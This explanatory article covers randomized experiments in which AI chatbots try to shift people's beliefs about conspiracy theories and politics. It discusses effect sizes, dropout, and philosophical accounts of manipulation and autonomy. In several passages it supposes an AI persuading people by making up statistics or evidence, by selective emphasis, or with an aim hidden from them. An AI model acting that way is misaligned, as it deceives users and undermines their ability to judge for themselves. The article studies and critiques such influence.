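# Randomized experiments on belief change after conversations with AI systems

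## How a conversation experiment measures belief change

Since 2024, researchers have run experiments in which people talk with an AI system and report, before and after, how strongly they hold an opinion. The AI is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to people's messages, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. In some experiments it argues against a conspiracy theory, and in others it argues for a policy or a political candidate. Tens of thousands of people have taken part, many of them American and British adults whom the researchers recruited and paid online. The researchers mainly want to find out how far these conversations shift opinions. The results also bear on whether the AI changed people's opinions in a way that respected their own judgment, though the size of the shift alone can't settle that question.

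In a field experiment published in 2016, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers door to door and found that one conversation could durably reduce prejudice against transgender people. Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Sacha Altay and colleagues tested chatbots that gave prewritten answers to common doubts about vaccines and genetically modified food.

### The order of events

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) shows the usual sequence. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and gave their reasons. The AI condensed the answer into a single sentence, the focal belief, which the participant rated on a slider from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a conversation in which the AI argued against the focal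 belief (60% in the first of the two studies) or one about a neutral topic (40%). After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated the same sentence again. The researchers surveyed the first study's participants again 10 days and two months later to estimate persistence, the share of the immediate effect still present.

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a change in belief to the conversation. People who choose to argue with a chatbot about the moon landing probably differ from people who don't, and they may already have been inclined to change their minds. Assigning conversations at random makes the two groups alike on average in age, stubbornness and every other trait, including traits nobody measured.

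Experiments on politics follow the same order with a few changes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave each of their 76,977 British participants a political issue instead of asking them to name a belief. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about the issue on a 0–100 scale. The researchers averaged the three ratings, which makes the measure less sensitive to one careless click. The conversation could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven.

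Debunking studies, in which the AI argues against a false or poorly supported belief, also exclude some people from the analysis. In the second study in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 2,082 people opened the survey and 903 reached the final analysis. The researchers removed, among others, people who named no conspiracy theory, rated theirs below 50 or said that the AI had summarized it wrongly. Such filters don't bias the comparison, because they use only answers from before the conversation, but they limit this result to people who believe a conspiracy theory and will say so in an online survey.

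The instructions to the AI are usually blunt. In both debunking papers, the researchers told the model to "very effectively persuade" the user and gave it the person's rating and written reasons so that it could answer those reasons directly. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and heavy use of facts. The simplest strategy was just an instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

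Studies differ in what they tell participants about the AI's aim. In the standard condition of *Just the Facts*, participants read that they would talk with an advanced AI, that the purpose was "to see how humans and AI can engage around complicated topics", and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". They were not told the AI's aim, and "neutral" is hard to reconcile with the instructions it had received. Other versions in the same paper announced the aim or presented the exchange as a debate. In the election experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), a news service of the journal's publisher. What participants were told is the first thing to check when comparing effect sizes across studies.

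### Points, percentages and standard deviations

The treatment effect is the average difference in the outcome between people whom chance put in the persuasive conversation and people whom it put in the control:

treatment effect = (mean second rating after persuasion) − (mean second rating in the control group)

In practice researchers usually estimate it with a regression that also takes account of where each person began:

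second rating = a + b × (first rating) + τ × T + error

Here T is 1 for people in the persuasive conversation and 0 for people in the control, and τ is the treatment effect. The term with b adjusts for chance differences between the groups' starting beliefs and makes the estimate more precise. For debunking, τ is negative, and most papers drop the minus sign and report a reduction.

The same result can be reported as three different numbers. Suppose that 200 people believe a conspiracy theory, with 100 in a persuasion group and 100 in a control group. Their first ratings average 80 in both groups, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their average) of 20. Afterwards, the persuasion group averages 64 and the control group averages 78.

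| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the persuasion group | 80 − 64 | 16 points |
| The same fall as a share of the starting value | 16 ÷ 80 | 20% |
| Fall in the control group | 80 − 78 | 2 points |
| Treatment effect | 16 − 2 | 14 points |
| Standardized effect (*d*) | 14 ÷ 20 | 0.7 |

A headline would probably call this a 20% reduction in belief, but that doesn't mean 20 of the 100 people gave the theory up. Suppose for simplicity that all 100 began at exactly 80. If each of them fell to 64, the new average would be 64 and everyone would still think the theory more likely true than false. The average would also be 64 if 20 people fell to 0 and the rest did not move, or if 40 people fell to 40 and the rest did not move. The number of people who moved from belief to disbelief would be 20 in the first of these cases and 40 in the second.

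A fall in average belief doesn't show how many people stopped believing, so they have to be counted separately. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, average belief in the standard debunking condition fell from 80.5 to 65.9, about 18% of its starting value. Of the people in that condition who began above the midpoint, 23.1% ended below it, against 1.5% in the control group. Most participants therefore still leaned towards the conspiracy theory afterwards, but less firmly. The 2024 experiments had a similar result. They reduced belief by about 20%, but most people still believed the theory afterwards, as Science News noted in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*. The reduction was still about 20% after a correction in September 2026, when Costello, Pennycook and Rand revised the public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through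 dialogues with AI*, and put the number of believers in the main analyses at 2,044.

Researchers use the standardized effect to compare studies that used different scales, but its size depends on the standard deviation they divide by. If the first ratings in the invented study had been closer together, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 14 points would have given a *d* of 1.4. Debunking studies are prone to this problem because they admit only people who rate their belief at 50 or more, so the first ratings cover only half the scale. In the first study of *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. The researchers divided the 10.9-point fall by the average of the two and got a *d* of 0.54; dividing by the first alone would have given about 0.70. For the second study, they used a different formula, dividing the difference between the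 two groups' falls by the standard deviation of the first ratings, and got a *d* of 0.88. When studies use the same scale, it is safer to compare changes in points.

### Why the control group also has a conversation

Belief ratings change even when nobody tries to persuade the person. One reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be closer to the average when repeated. For example, someone whose confidence in a claim varies between 45 and 65 may qualify for a debunking study if they rate it 60 that day, but not if they rate it 46. On average, the people who qualify have given a first rating above their usual level, so their second rating would tend to be lower even without a conversation.

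Asking people about a belief twice may also affect their answers. Someone who has just written out the evidence for a belief may notice that there is less of it than they thought. Costello and colleagues tested one version of this possibility in *Just the Facts* by having some participants rate the belief before they elaborated on their evidence. Belief fell by 10.3 points in this group and by 10.9 points with the usual order, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

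In a control conversation, participants chat with an AI about an unrelated topic. This addresses both problems because they pass the same filters, answer the same questions and spend a similar amount of time typing to an AI. In *Just the Facts*, the control group talked about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. Their belief in the focal conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points, a small drift compared with the 14.6-point fall in the debunking group. The paper's first study had no such control group, so about one point of its 10.9-point fall probably did not come from the arguments.

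The measurement depends on what the second group does. If that group reads a written message making the same case, the difference between the groups measures how much conversation adds to reading, but it gives little information about whether persuasion worked at all.

### What a control conversation cannot fix

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start. If more people then drop out of one group than the other, the groups may no longer be alike. Suppose the participants who most resent contradiction close the browser halfway through the debunking chat. Those who remain are easier to persuade, so the estimated effect is too large.

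The second study in *Just the Facts* had a mild imbalance in dropout. In the debunking conversation, 18 of 354 people (5.1%) left without giving a second rating, compared with 5 of 208 (2.4%) in the control. Eight of those 23 people never received a first message from the AI because of a technical failure. When the researchers reran the analysis assuming that no one who left had changed their mind, the effect shrank from 13.2 points to 12.5. That assumption is cautious but not the worst case, since an angry participant might have become more convinced. But even if belief had risen by 20 points in all 18 people who left the debunking conversation, by simple arithmetic the effect would shrink by only about one more point.

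The imbalance was larger in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), where 32 people left the debunking conversation, 3 left the unrelated one, and none left a third condition in which participants received a list of information. Besides assuming no change for the dropouts, the researchers calculated Lee bounds. This method removes people from the group that kept more of its members until both groups have kept the same share. It does this twice, first removing those with the highest outcomes and then those with the lowest, to give the largest and smallest plausible effects. It assumes that being in one group rather than the other can't make some people leave and others stay. Every effect that had been significant stayed on the same side of zero, although the range for one outcome reached roughly zero when sampling error was added.

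Other experiments lost fewer participants, though the losses were seldom perfectly even across conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, and their main results held when they filled in missing answers with participants' first ratings. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, had up to 2.9% of outcomes missing in a chatbot condition and 0.1% in the placebo. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), fewer people dropped out of the AI and control conditions in two of the four studies, but the AI's advantage over human persuaders held under Lee bounds. Dropout on this scale is very unlikely to produce an effect of ten points or more, though it can reduce one slightly.

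Demand effects, in which participants guess what answer the researcher hopes for and give it, are harder to rule out. Someone who has spent eight minutes hearing that their theory is wrong, and then sees the same slider again, can easily guess. A control group that chats about cats doesn't correct for this, because that conversation gives no hint of which answer the researcher wants. Participants may also feel pressure to stick to their original answer, since the second question in *Just the Facts* reminds them of it and some will want to look consistent.

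Researchers usually don't tell participants the purpose of the experiment, so that knowing it doesn't influence their answers. The small exploratory experiment in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) took this precaution, and also did not draw attention to how its chatbots framed their arguments. But after the chat it asked participants "to reassess" their opinion on public spending, wording that practically encourages a change. Withholding the purpose may make the measurement more accurate, but it also leaves participants unaware that the conversation is meant to change their minds.

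A better check is to measure choices that involve real money. One of the studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered shoppers towards sponsored books, and the researchers then offered each person a dollar in place of the book they had picked. Shoppers who had only been humoring the chatbot should have taken the money, but the shoppers it had steered valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen without its persuasion. Few studies of conspiracy theories or policy include a similar test, and most of their figures rest on what people say about themselves a minute after the conversation ends.

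### Beliefs and attitudes

The same 0–100 slider can measure either a factual belief or an attitude. A factual belief is a view about how the world is, for instance that the United States government staged the moon landings. Evidence can show it to be true or false, so a change in the rating can be judged as moving toward or away from the truth. An attitude is a view for or against something, such as a higher minimum wage or a candidate for president. It may rest on factual beliefs, but it also depends on values, so someone who has all the facts right could still take either side.

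The line between factual beliefs and attitudes is blurry. Some conspiracies have turned out to be real, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge, and a believer's theory may be partly true. Many political attitudes also rest on claims that anyone could look up, such as whether crime has risen or what a policy costs. When a study measures an attitude, researchers can check the claims the AI made, but they mostly cannot check whether the listener's final attitude is correct.

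Points on the two kinds of scale are therefore not interchangeable. A ten-point drop in confidence that a statement is true is not obviously a bigger or smaller change than a ten-point rise in agreement with a tax. Debunking studies also keep only believers, whose ratings have a lot of room to fall, while political studies often include people who already agreed with the AI and had little room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across all participants, but by 15.2 among those who had disagreed at the start. The slider doesn't record why a person moved in either kind of study, so a voter's ten-point shift adds the same amount to the average whether the figures they heard were accurate or invented.

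## What it means for influence to respect autonomy

To say whether a conversation respected a person's judgment, researchers need a view of which ways of changing a mind do so. Philosophers have several, and most start by contrasting rational persuasion with coercion. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence the listener can assess, while coercion leaves the target no reasonable alternative, usually through a threat. Manipulation is commonly thought to differ from both, but philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

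Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys competing accounts of manipulation. It begins with ten tactics that a man called Irving might use to change Tonya's plans after honest reasons have failed. Irving might exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Most people would call nearly all ten manipulation. A good definition should cover them but not influence that nobody minds, and every definition so far has trouble doing both.

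### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

A common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked the way people imagine. But if manipulation has to bypass reasoning entirely, none of Irving's ten tactics qualifies, because Tonya can think about every one of them. A broader definition would include any influence that works by something other than reasons. Under that definition, a health agency that shows smokers frightening pictures of what smoking does is manipulating them, and so is anyone who dresses up for a job interview.

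The strict version also misses the most obvious way for a chatbot to mislead someone, which is to make up a statistic. This works through the listener's reasoning, because they see that the number bears on the question and draw a sensible conclusion from it. For this reason, some philosophers describe manipulation as damage to reasoning. Moti Gorin calls it influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and Massimo Renzo thinks the manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons so that they respond badly. Noggle worries that "reasons" in such accounts can mean several things, including what is really in the person's interest and what they would accept as a reason.

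Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation in *Online Manipulation* as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. They argue that the deeper harm is to autonomy, even when the victim also loses money. Their account handles deception and misdirection well, but it wrongly excludes the case of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The nagging still seems like manipulation, even though the parent knows exactly what the teenager is doing and why.

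Some defenders reply that only the influencer's intention has to be hidden. This doesn't resolve the case of the teenager, and it raises a new problem for debunking studies. In the standard condition of *Just the Facts*, participants could read every argument, but they didn't know that the AI had instructions to change their minds. If a hidden aim is enough for manipulation, that conversation was manipulative however good the evidence was, but it probably wasn't if manipulation must also exploit a weakness.

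### Trickery and pressure

A second group of philosophers argues that a manipulator tricks someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unfounded suspicion or more guilt than the situation deserves. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential and grants that it fits many standard cases, but rejects it.

With chatbots, it is hard to settle whose standard decides that a belief is faulty. In one version of the account, the influencer must think the belief is faulty. If a language model gives a wrong crime figure that nobody intended it to give, there was no trick, because no one regarded the figure as false, yet the listener is as badly misled as they would be by a lie. In the other version, the belief only has to be faulty in fact. The wrong crime figure then counts as a trick, but so does the honest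 mistake of a teacher who repeats an outdated number from an old textbook.

Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out nagging and emotional blackmail, which need not involve false beliefs. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King instead place manipulation on a scale of pressure between rational persuasion and coercion. In their example, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with her. But a friend who truthfully says he'll be upset if you drive home drunk is also applying pressure, and few people would call him a manipulator. The account also leaves out people who manipulate by lying politely, without applying pressure. Most of its supporters therefore claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure.

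Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more of Irving's tactics but leaves open what the two have in common. Noggle proposes that both work by inducing a mistake, since people who give in to pressure act against their better judgment. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will succeed and instead compares each case with clear examples of manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the particular feature people object to and asking whether it is a problem. Her approach suits experiments because researchers can observe features such as false claims and hidden aims, but they cannot settle the definition by measurement.

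### When the influencer is a machine

Irving intends to change Tonya's mind. It is less clear whether a language model intends anything, which matters if manipulation requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that win a candidate more votes. Such an algorithm could end up using methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. We could drop the requirement of intent, say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care.

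Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator wants a result and disregards whether the method shows the other person any reason for it. This plausibly describes a language model that has been told only to be as persuasive as possible. A difficult case for this view is a defense lawyer who would use any argument that worked, but whose client is innocent and has the documents to prove it. The jurors hear only good reasons, yet on Klenk's view the lawyer may still have manipulated them.

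Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish rationally persuasive AI from manipulative AI in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). Rationally persuasive AI relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and trustworthy evidence, while manipulative AI exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. The paper also separates harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome, so an AI can wrong a person by how it changes their mind even if nothing bad follows.

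Their distinction is hard to apply when a bias is unavoidable. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die. Both statements are true, and a surgeon has to say one of them first. Some philosophers conclude that choosing the more effective wording can't be manipulation, since any wording will influence the patient. Noggle replies that a man on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. A chatbot faces the surgeon's problem in every reply, because it has to leave out most of the relevant facts and put the rest in some order.

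### Autonomy as reflective endorsement

The accounts so far concern what the influencer does, but another tradition focuses on the person whose mind has changed. In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want to be rid of the craving, so if he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he rejects. Gerald Dworkin developed a related view in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), which defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and values and either accept them or try to change them.

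Frankfurt and Dworkin wrote mainly about desires, but their idea extends fairly naturally to epistemic autonomy, the capacity to form and revise beliefs by assessing reasons for oneself. If a conversation with an AI changes someone's belief, one can ask whether they would stand by the new belief if they thought it over and knew how they came to hold it.

Thorough manipulation can also lead people to endorse the change in their beliefs. Someone who joins a conspiracy movement because of forged documents may be grateful to the forger for opening their eyes. In an extreme thought experiment from the philosophy of free will, a manipulator reprograms nearly all of a person's beliefs and values, and the victim then approves of the change by standards that came from the manipulator. To address this, Dworkin required the reflection itself to be free of manipulation, but then we need to know what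 manipulation is before we can use endorsement as a test. Experimenters can partly address the problem by telling participants everything, including which claims were false, before asking whether they endorse the change.

Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much of what is wrong with manipulation. She argues that the manipulated person still makes the choice, and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. One reply is that false information makes people less able to reach goals they chose for themselves, which reduces their autonomy in some sense. This reply seems stronger for beliefs than for choices. A person who asks whether a vaccine is safe wants the right answer, and a false statistic directly defeats that purpose.

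Manipulation can also benefit the person being manipulated. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, and Irving tricks her into keeping to that decision when she wavers. He may have been right to do it, but an honest way of helping her would have been better. The same could be said of an AI that used invented evidence to talk someone out of a false conspiracy theory, because the person would then hold a more accurate belief for a bad reason.

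### What AI developers say their models should do

Two large developers have written norms about user autonomy, and both draw on several of these accounts. Anthropic published its current framework, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026 and uses it to train its Claude models. It defines manipulation as influencing beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. Claude may use evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments, and may appeal to emotion where the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it should not exploit psychological weaknesses. The ban on deception includes misleading people with technically true statements or selective emphasis, so a one-sided selection of accurate facts can break it.

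Under a separate norm, Claude should preserve autonomy by offering balanced perspectives where relevant, being wary of promoting its own views, and encouraging independent thinking. Anthropic justifies this partly by scale, because one model talks to so many people that a small push in each conversation could have an outsized effect on society. Anthropic also offers a rule of thumb close to the hidden-influence account, which treats it as a red flag if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects them to be upset to find out. A debunking conversation could raise this flag even if every claim in it were accurate, since some participants might well resent learning that the AI's job was to change their minds.

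These norms have limits that are relevant to the experiments. They apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts, so Anthropic does not consider a persuasive essay that a user requested to be a lie. Businesses that build on Claude can also turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. Claude's rules on harm cover whether it should help someone else manipulate people.

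OpenAI has changed its position on persuasion in its equivalent document, the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reports that the first version, from 2024, included the default *Don't try to change anyone's mind*. Taken literally, this would have made it awkward for a model to correct a user's false belief. By February 2025, OpenAI wanted its models to help users make their own decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. The October version added a commitment not to allow anyone to use OpenAI's models for targeted or scaled manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy (OpenAI, 2025).

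On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest revision, which organizes the document around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Objectivity remains the default. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not infer that preference from what the person seems to want to hear. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

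Since a developer can ask a model for a one-sided perspective, researchers who instruct it to persuade are not obviously overriding its guidelines. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Such guidelines describe a company's aims, so researchers have to measure how a model behaves when someone tells it to win an argument.

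### Why the size of a shift cannot decide

It is tempting to think that a very large change of mind must be suspicious, or that a small one must be harmless. Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change someone's confidence, shows why neither follows. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

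Someone who is 80% confident in a conspiracy theory puts the odds that it is true at 4 to 1. Suppose an AI shows them evidence that is four times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. That evidence should divide their odds by four, which makes the odds even and their confidence 50%. A drop of 30 points is therefore the right response, and someone whose confidence dropped by only 5 points would have given good evidence too little weight.

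Now suppose the AI made the evidence up. A listener who trusts the AI and finds the evidence equally strong does the same calculation and also falls to 50%. The researcher's slider records a 30-point drop in both cases. But if the AI would have produced this evidence whether or not the theory was true, the evidence gives the listener no information about the theory. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and a listener who knew this would have stayed at 80%.

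Between these extremes, how much the listener's belief should move depends on how much they should trust the source. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be honest or to produce such evidence regardless of the facts. The probability of seeing the evidence is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if the theory is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it is false.

| What the listener knows about the AI | Ratio | Confidence afterwards | Fall |
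|---|---|---|---|
| It reports evidence honestly | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = ¼ | 50% | 30 points |
| There is an even chance that it would say this regardless | 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = ⅔ | 73% | 7 points |
| It would say this regardless | 1 | 80% | 0 points |

The average fall of 14.6 points in the standard debunking condition of *Just the Facts* could therefore be too large, too small or about right. To judge it, we would have to know how strong the evidence was and how much trust the AI deserved. Bayes' rule applies to attitudes only through the factual beliefs they are based on.

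### Trusting a source

The listener who believed the invented evidence may have reasoned well. People constantly accept things they can't check, and John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that deferring to an expert is sometimes more rational than thinking a question through alone. His argument is a serious objection to any test that requires people to assess each argument for themselves. If an AI knows more than the user about vaccines or tax law, a user who takes its word may be using good judgment about whom to believe.

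Anthropic's constitution compares healthy reliance on AI with reliance on a good doctor, an encyclopedia or a specialist. This requires that the source be reliable and that people's trust in it depend on whether it is reliable. Someone who would believe an encyclopedia no matter how many errors it contained fails the second condition, even if the encyclopedia is accurate.

The objection therefore only moves the check from the argument to the source. Somebody still has to establish that the source is reliable for this kind of question and under the instructions it has received. A model may have earned a user's trust by answering hundreds of everyday questions correctly, but that record comes mostly from conversations in which nobody had told it to push one side. It is weak evidence about a conversation in which somebody has. Participants in an experiment who don't know about the instruction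 are poorly placed to notice the difference. They usually have only a few minutes and whatever the researchers have said about the AI to go on.

A listener can be rational to trust a speaker and still be manipulated. Patients are generally right to believe their doctors, but a doctor who lies to a patient about a test result has manipulated them, even though the patient made no mistake.

### Six questions an experiment can answer

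Following Barnhill's suggestion, we can take the features each account treats as important and ask which ones we could observe in an experiment. Six questions cover most of them.

| Question | What researchers can record | Accounts that support the question |
|---|---|---|
| Were the AI's claims true? | Fact-checks of what it wrote | Trickery; failing to track reasons |
| Did the belief become more accurate? | Ratings of statements whose truth is known | Epistemic autonomy, since assessing reasons well should usually lead toward the truth |
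| Does the method favor the true side? | How far the same AI moves people when it argues for the truth and for a falsehood | Failing to track reasons; Klenk's carelessness |
| Did the person know who was speaking and to what end? | What researchers disclosed and what participants understood | Hidden influence |
| Can the belief still be revised? | Changes after new evidence or a correction | Bypassing reason; Dworkin's capacity for critical reflection |
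| Does the person endorse the change later? | Answers in a later survey, after full disclosure | Reflective endorsement; pressure, since people who gave in to it may withdraw their agreement once it stops |

The first two questions can have different answers. An AI could make someone's belief about a vaccine less accurate without saying anything false, by listing every known side effect and none of the benefits. It could also use false statements to argue against a false theory. Attitudes seldom have a correct answer, so judging influence on them depends more on whether the AI's claims are accurate.

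The third question is whether a method favors true claims over many conversations. If an AI could argue just as convincingly for a false claim as for a true one, a convincing case would be equally likely either way. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so by Bayes' rule, sounding convincing would be no evidence for the claim. Researchers measure this by assigning the same model to argue both sides and comparing how far people move. The difference is called the truth advantage. A method can fail this test even if it moved someone toward the truth in one conversation.

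People can know who is speaking to them without knowing what the speaker wants. The Anthropic usage policy that takes effect on November 12, 2026 bans bots that pose as humans, along with fake reviews and fake news sites, according to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*. A chatbot could comply with the ban on posing as human by saying that it is an AI, and the user might still not know that a campaign had paid for it.

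Researchers often measure whether an effect lasts, but a lasting belief isn't necessarily hard to revise. Someone may still hold it two months later because the evidence was good. To answer the fifth question, a researcher would have to give people a reason to change their minds again, for example by telling them that one of the AI's main claims was false, and see whether they respond. A belief that persisted after losing its only support would be worrying, whichever side it favored.

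The last question, whether people endorse the change in their beliefs, is the easiest to ask, but the answers are probably the easiest to misread. People may endorse a change because they dislike admitting that they were fooled, or because the conversation has altered the standards they judge by. Their approval is more informative when they know the AI's instructions and errors and have heard the other side. Deliberative polls, in which people discuss balanced briefing material before they answer, are one attempt to create such conditions.

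## Experiments that argue against conspiracy theories and other false beliefs

Psychologists have often doubted that evidence does much to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. According to a popular account, people adopt these theories to meet a need, such as feeling in control, certain or unique, and so they find ways to ignore whatever contradicts them. Earlier attempts to change conspiracy beliefs gave some support to these doubts. A meta-analysis of 273 effects from those attempts found an average standardized effect of only 0.16.

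In their 2024 paper in *Science*, Costello and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation. Committed believers tend to know a lot about their theory, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard leaflet will miss many of them. A language model can reply to whatever reason the person gives, and its training text covers most well-known theories.

### The 2024 experiments

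In the first study, American participants began by rating 15 popular conspiracy theories. They then described their own theory, what evidence or events had first convinced them of it, and how they reconciled that evidence with the usual account. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo received these answers before its first message, so if someone doubted the official account of the September 11 attacks because of how one building fell, the AI could start with that building.

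The AI had no internet access. The researchers did not limit the length of its replies, which often ran to hundreds of words with headings and lists.

In the second study, the researchers dropped the 15 ratings, in case the list had prompted people to name theories they would not otherwise have thought of. They also asked about conspiracy theories more indirectly, and disabled pasting so that participants couldn't easily get another chatbot to write their answers.

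| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Believers after screening (corrected in 2026) | 748 | 1,346 |
| Treatment effect (2024 manuscript) | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Fall in the debunking group, as a share of starting belief | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| The same fall in the control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Both intervals are far from zero, so chance is a very poor explanation for the results. In the first study, 27.4% of believers in the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they had come to think their theory more likely false than true. In the control group, 2.4% did.

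The AI wrote the sentence that participants rated, so it might have worded the theory in a way that was easy to give up. The researchers checked this with 303 people whose theory closely resembled one of the 15 standard theories they had rated at the start, and found an effect of 12.0 points on those standard items. They also ran a smaller study with people from Lucid, a survey supplier whose respondents tend to pay less attention, and found an effect of 11.0 points.

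The effect didn't differ significantly between types of theory. It was 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 for theories about COVID-19. One might have expected believers to resist persuasion more on these subjects, because both divided Americans along party lines.

### Firm believers

The conversations had less effect on the people of most concern, those who have built a theory into their view of the world. In the second study, participants rated how important their theory was to their beliefs, from 0 to 8, and those who gave higher ratings changed their belief in it less. At the top of the scale the effect was 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4), so the true effect in this group could be close to zero or nearly as large as the average.

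The conversations reduced belief even among people who tended to believe conspiracy theories. The tenth of participants with the strongest belief in 15 popular theories endorsed nearly all of them, yet their belief in the theory they discussed fell by 9.1 points more than in the control group.

Costello and colleagues also used an algorithm to search for subgroups with different effects. The estimated effects were all reductions in belief, ranging from 6.6 to 20.5 points. These are averages for people with similar characteristics, so some individuals' belief may have stayed the same or risen.

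Trust in generative AI and trust in institutions both consistently predicted larger effects. But even among people with minimal trust in AI, the estimated reductions were between 6.7 and 13.6 points.

All these people had agreed to take a paid survey and write about their views. The researchers acknowledge that members of active conspiracy groups may respond differently, and that many entrenched believers wouldn't choose to talk to such a chatbot.

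### Effects on other theories

Participants in the first study rated the 15 popular theories again after the conversation. The researchers left out any theory that matched the one a participant had discussed. Average belief in the remaining theories fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group, a difference of nearly 5 points.

The drop was larger for theories that participants had believed beforehand, at 9.4 points after debunking and 3.3 after the control conversation. The fall in the control group is probably regression to the mean. Subtracting that fall leaves a spillover of about 6 points to theories that the AI had not argued against.

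In the second study, the researchers asked about intentions. People who had the debunking conversation were more willing to unfollow or ignore social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their interest in joining a protest in support of the theory didn't change significantly, but few had been interested to begin with.

The researchers also tried to measure a real action by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asking whether the participant would sign it. They dropped the measure because many of the petitions didn't actually oppose the theory. For example, someone who thought the government was hiding aliens received a petition for more transparency about aliens, which a believer could happily sign.

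### The correction and the replications

In 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while a journal looks into it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the authors had learned that some published values were hard to reproduce from the public data. They investigated and found that the analysis code did not apply the screening criteria consistently with the paper's description, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset.

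The screening problem seems to show up in the 2024 manuscript's participant counts. The manuscript lists the second study's sample as 1,553, but its counts of men, women and people of another gender add up to 1,407. The missing 146 people are 9.4% of the sample, which is also the share who did not accept the AI's summary of their theory as accurate. The researchers wrote that they had excluded people with inaccurate summaries.

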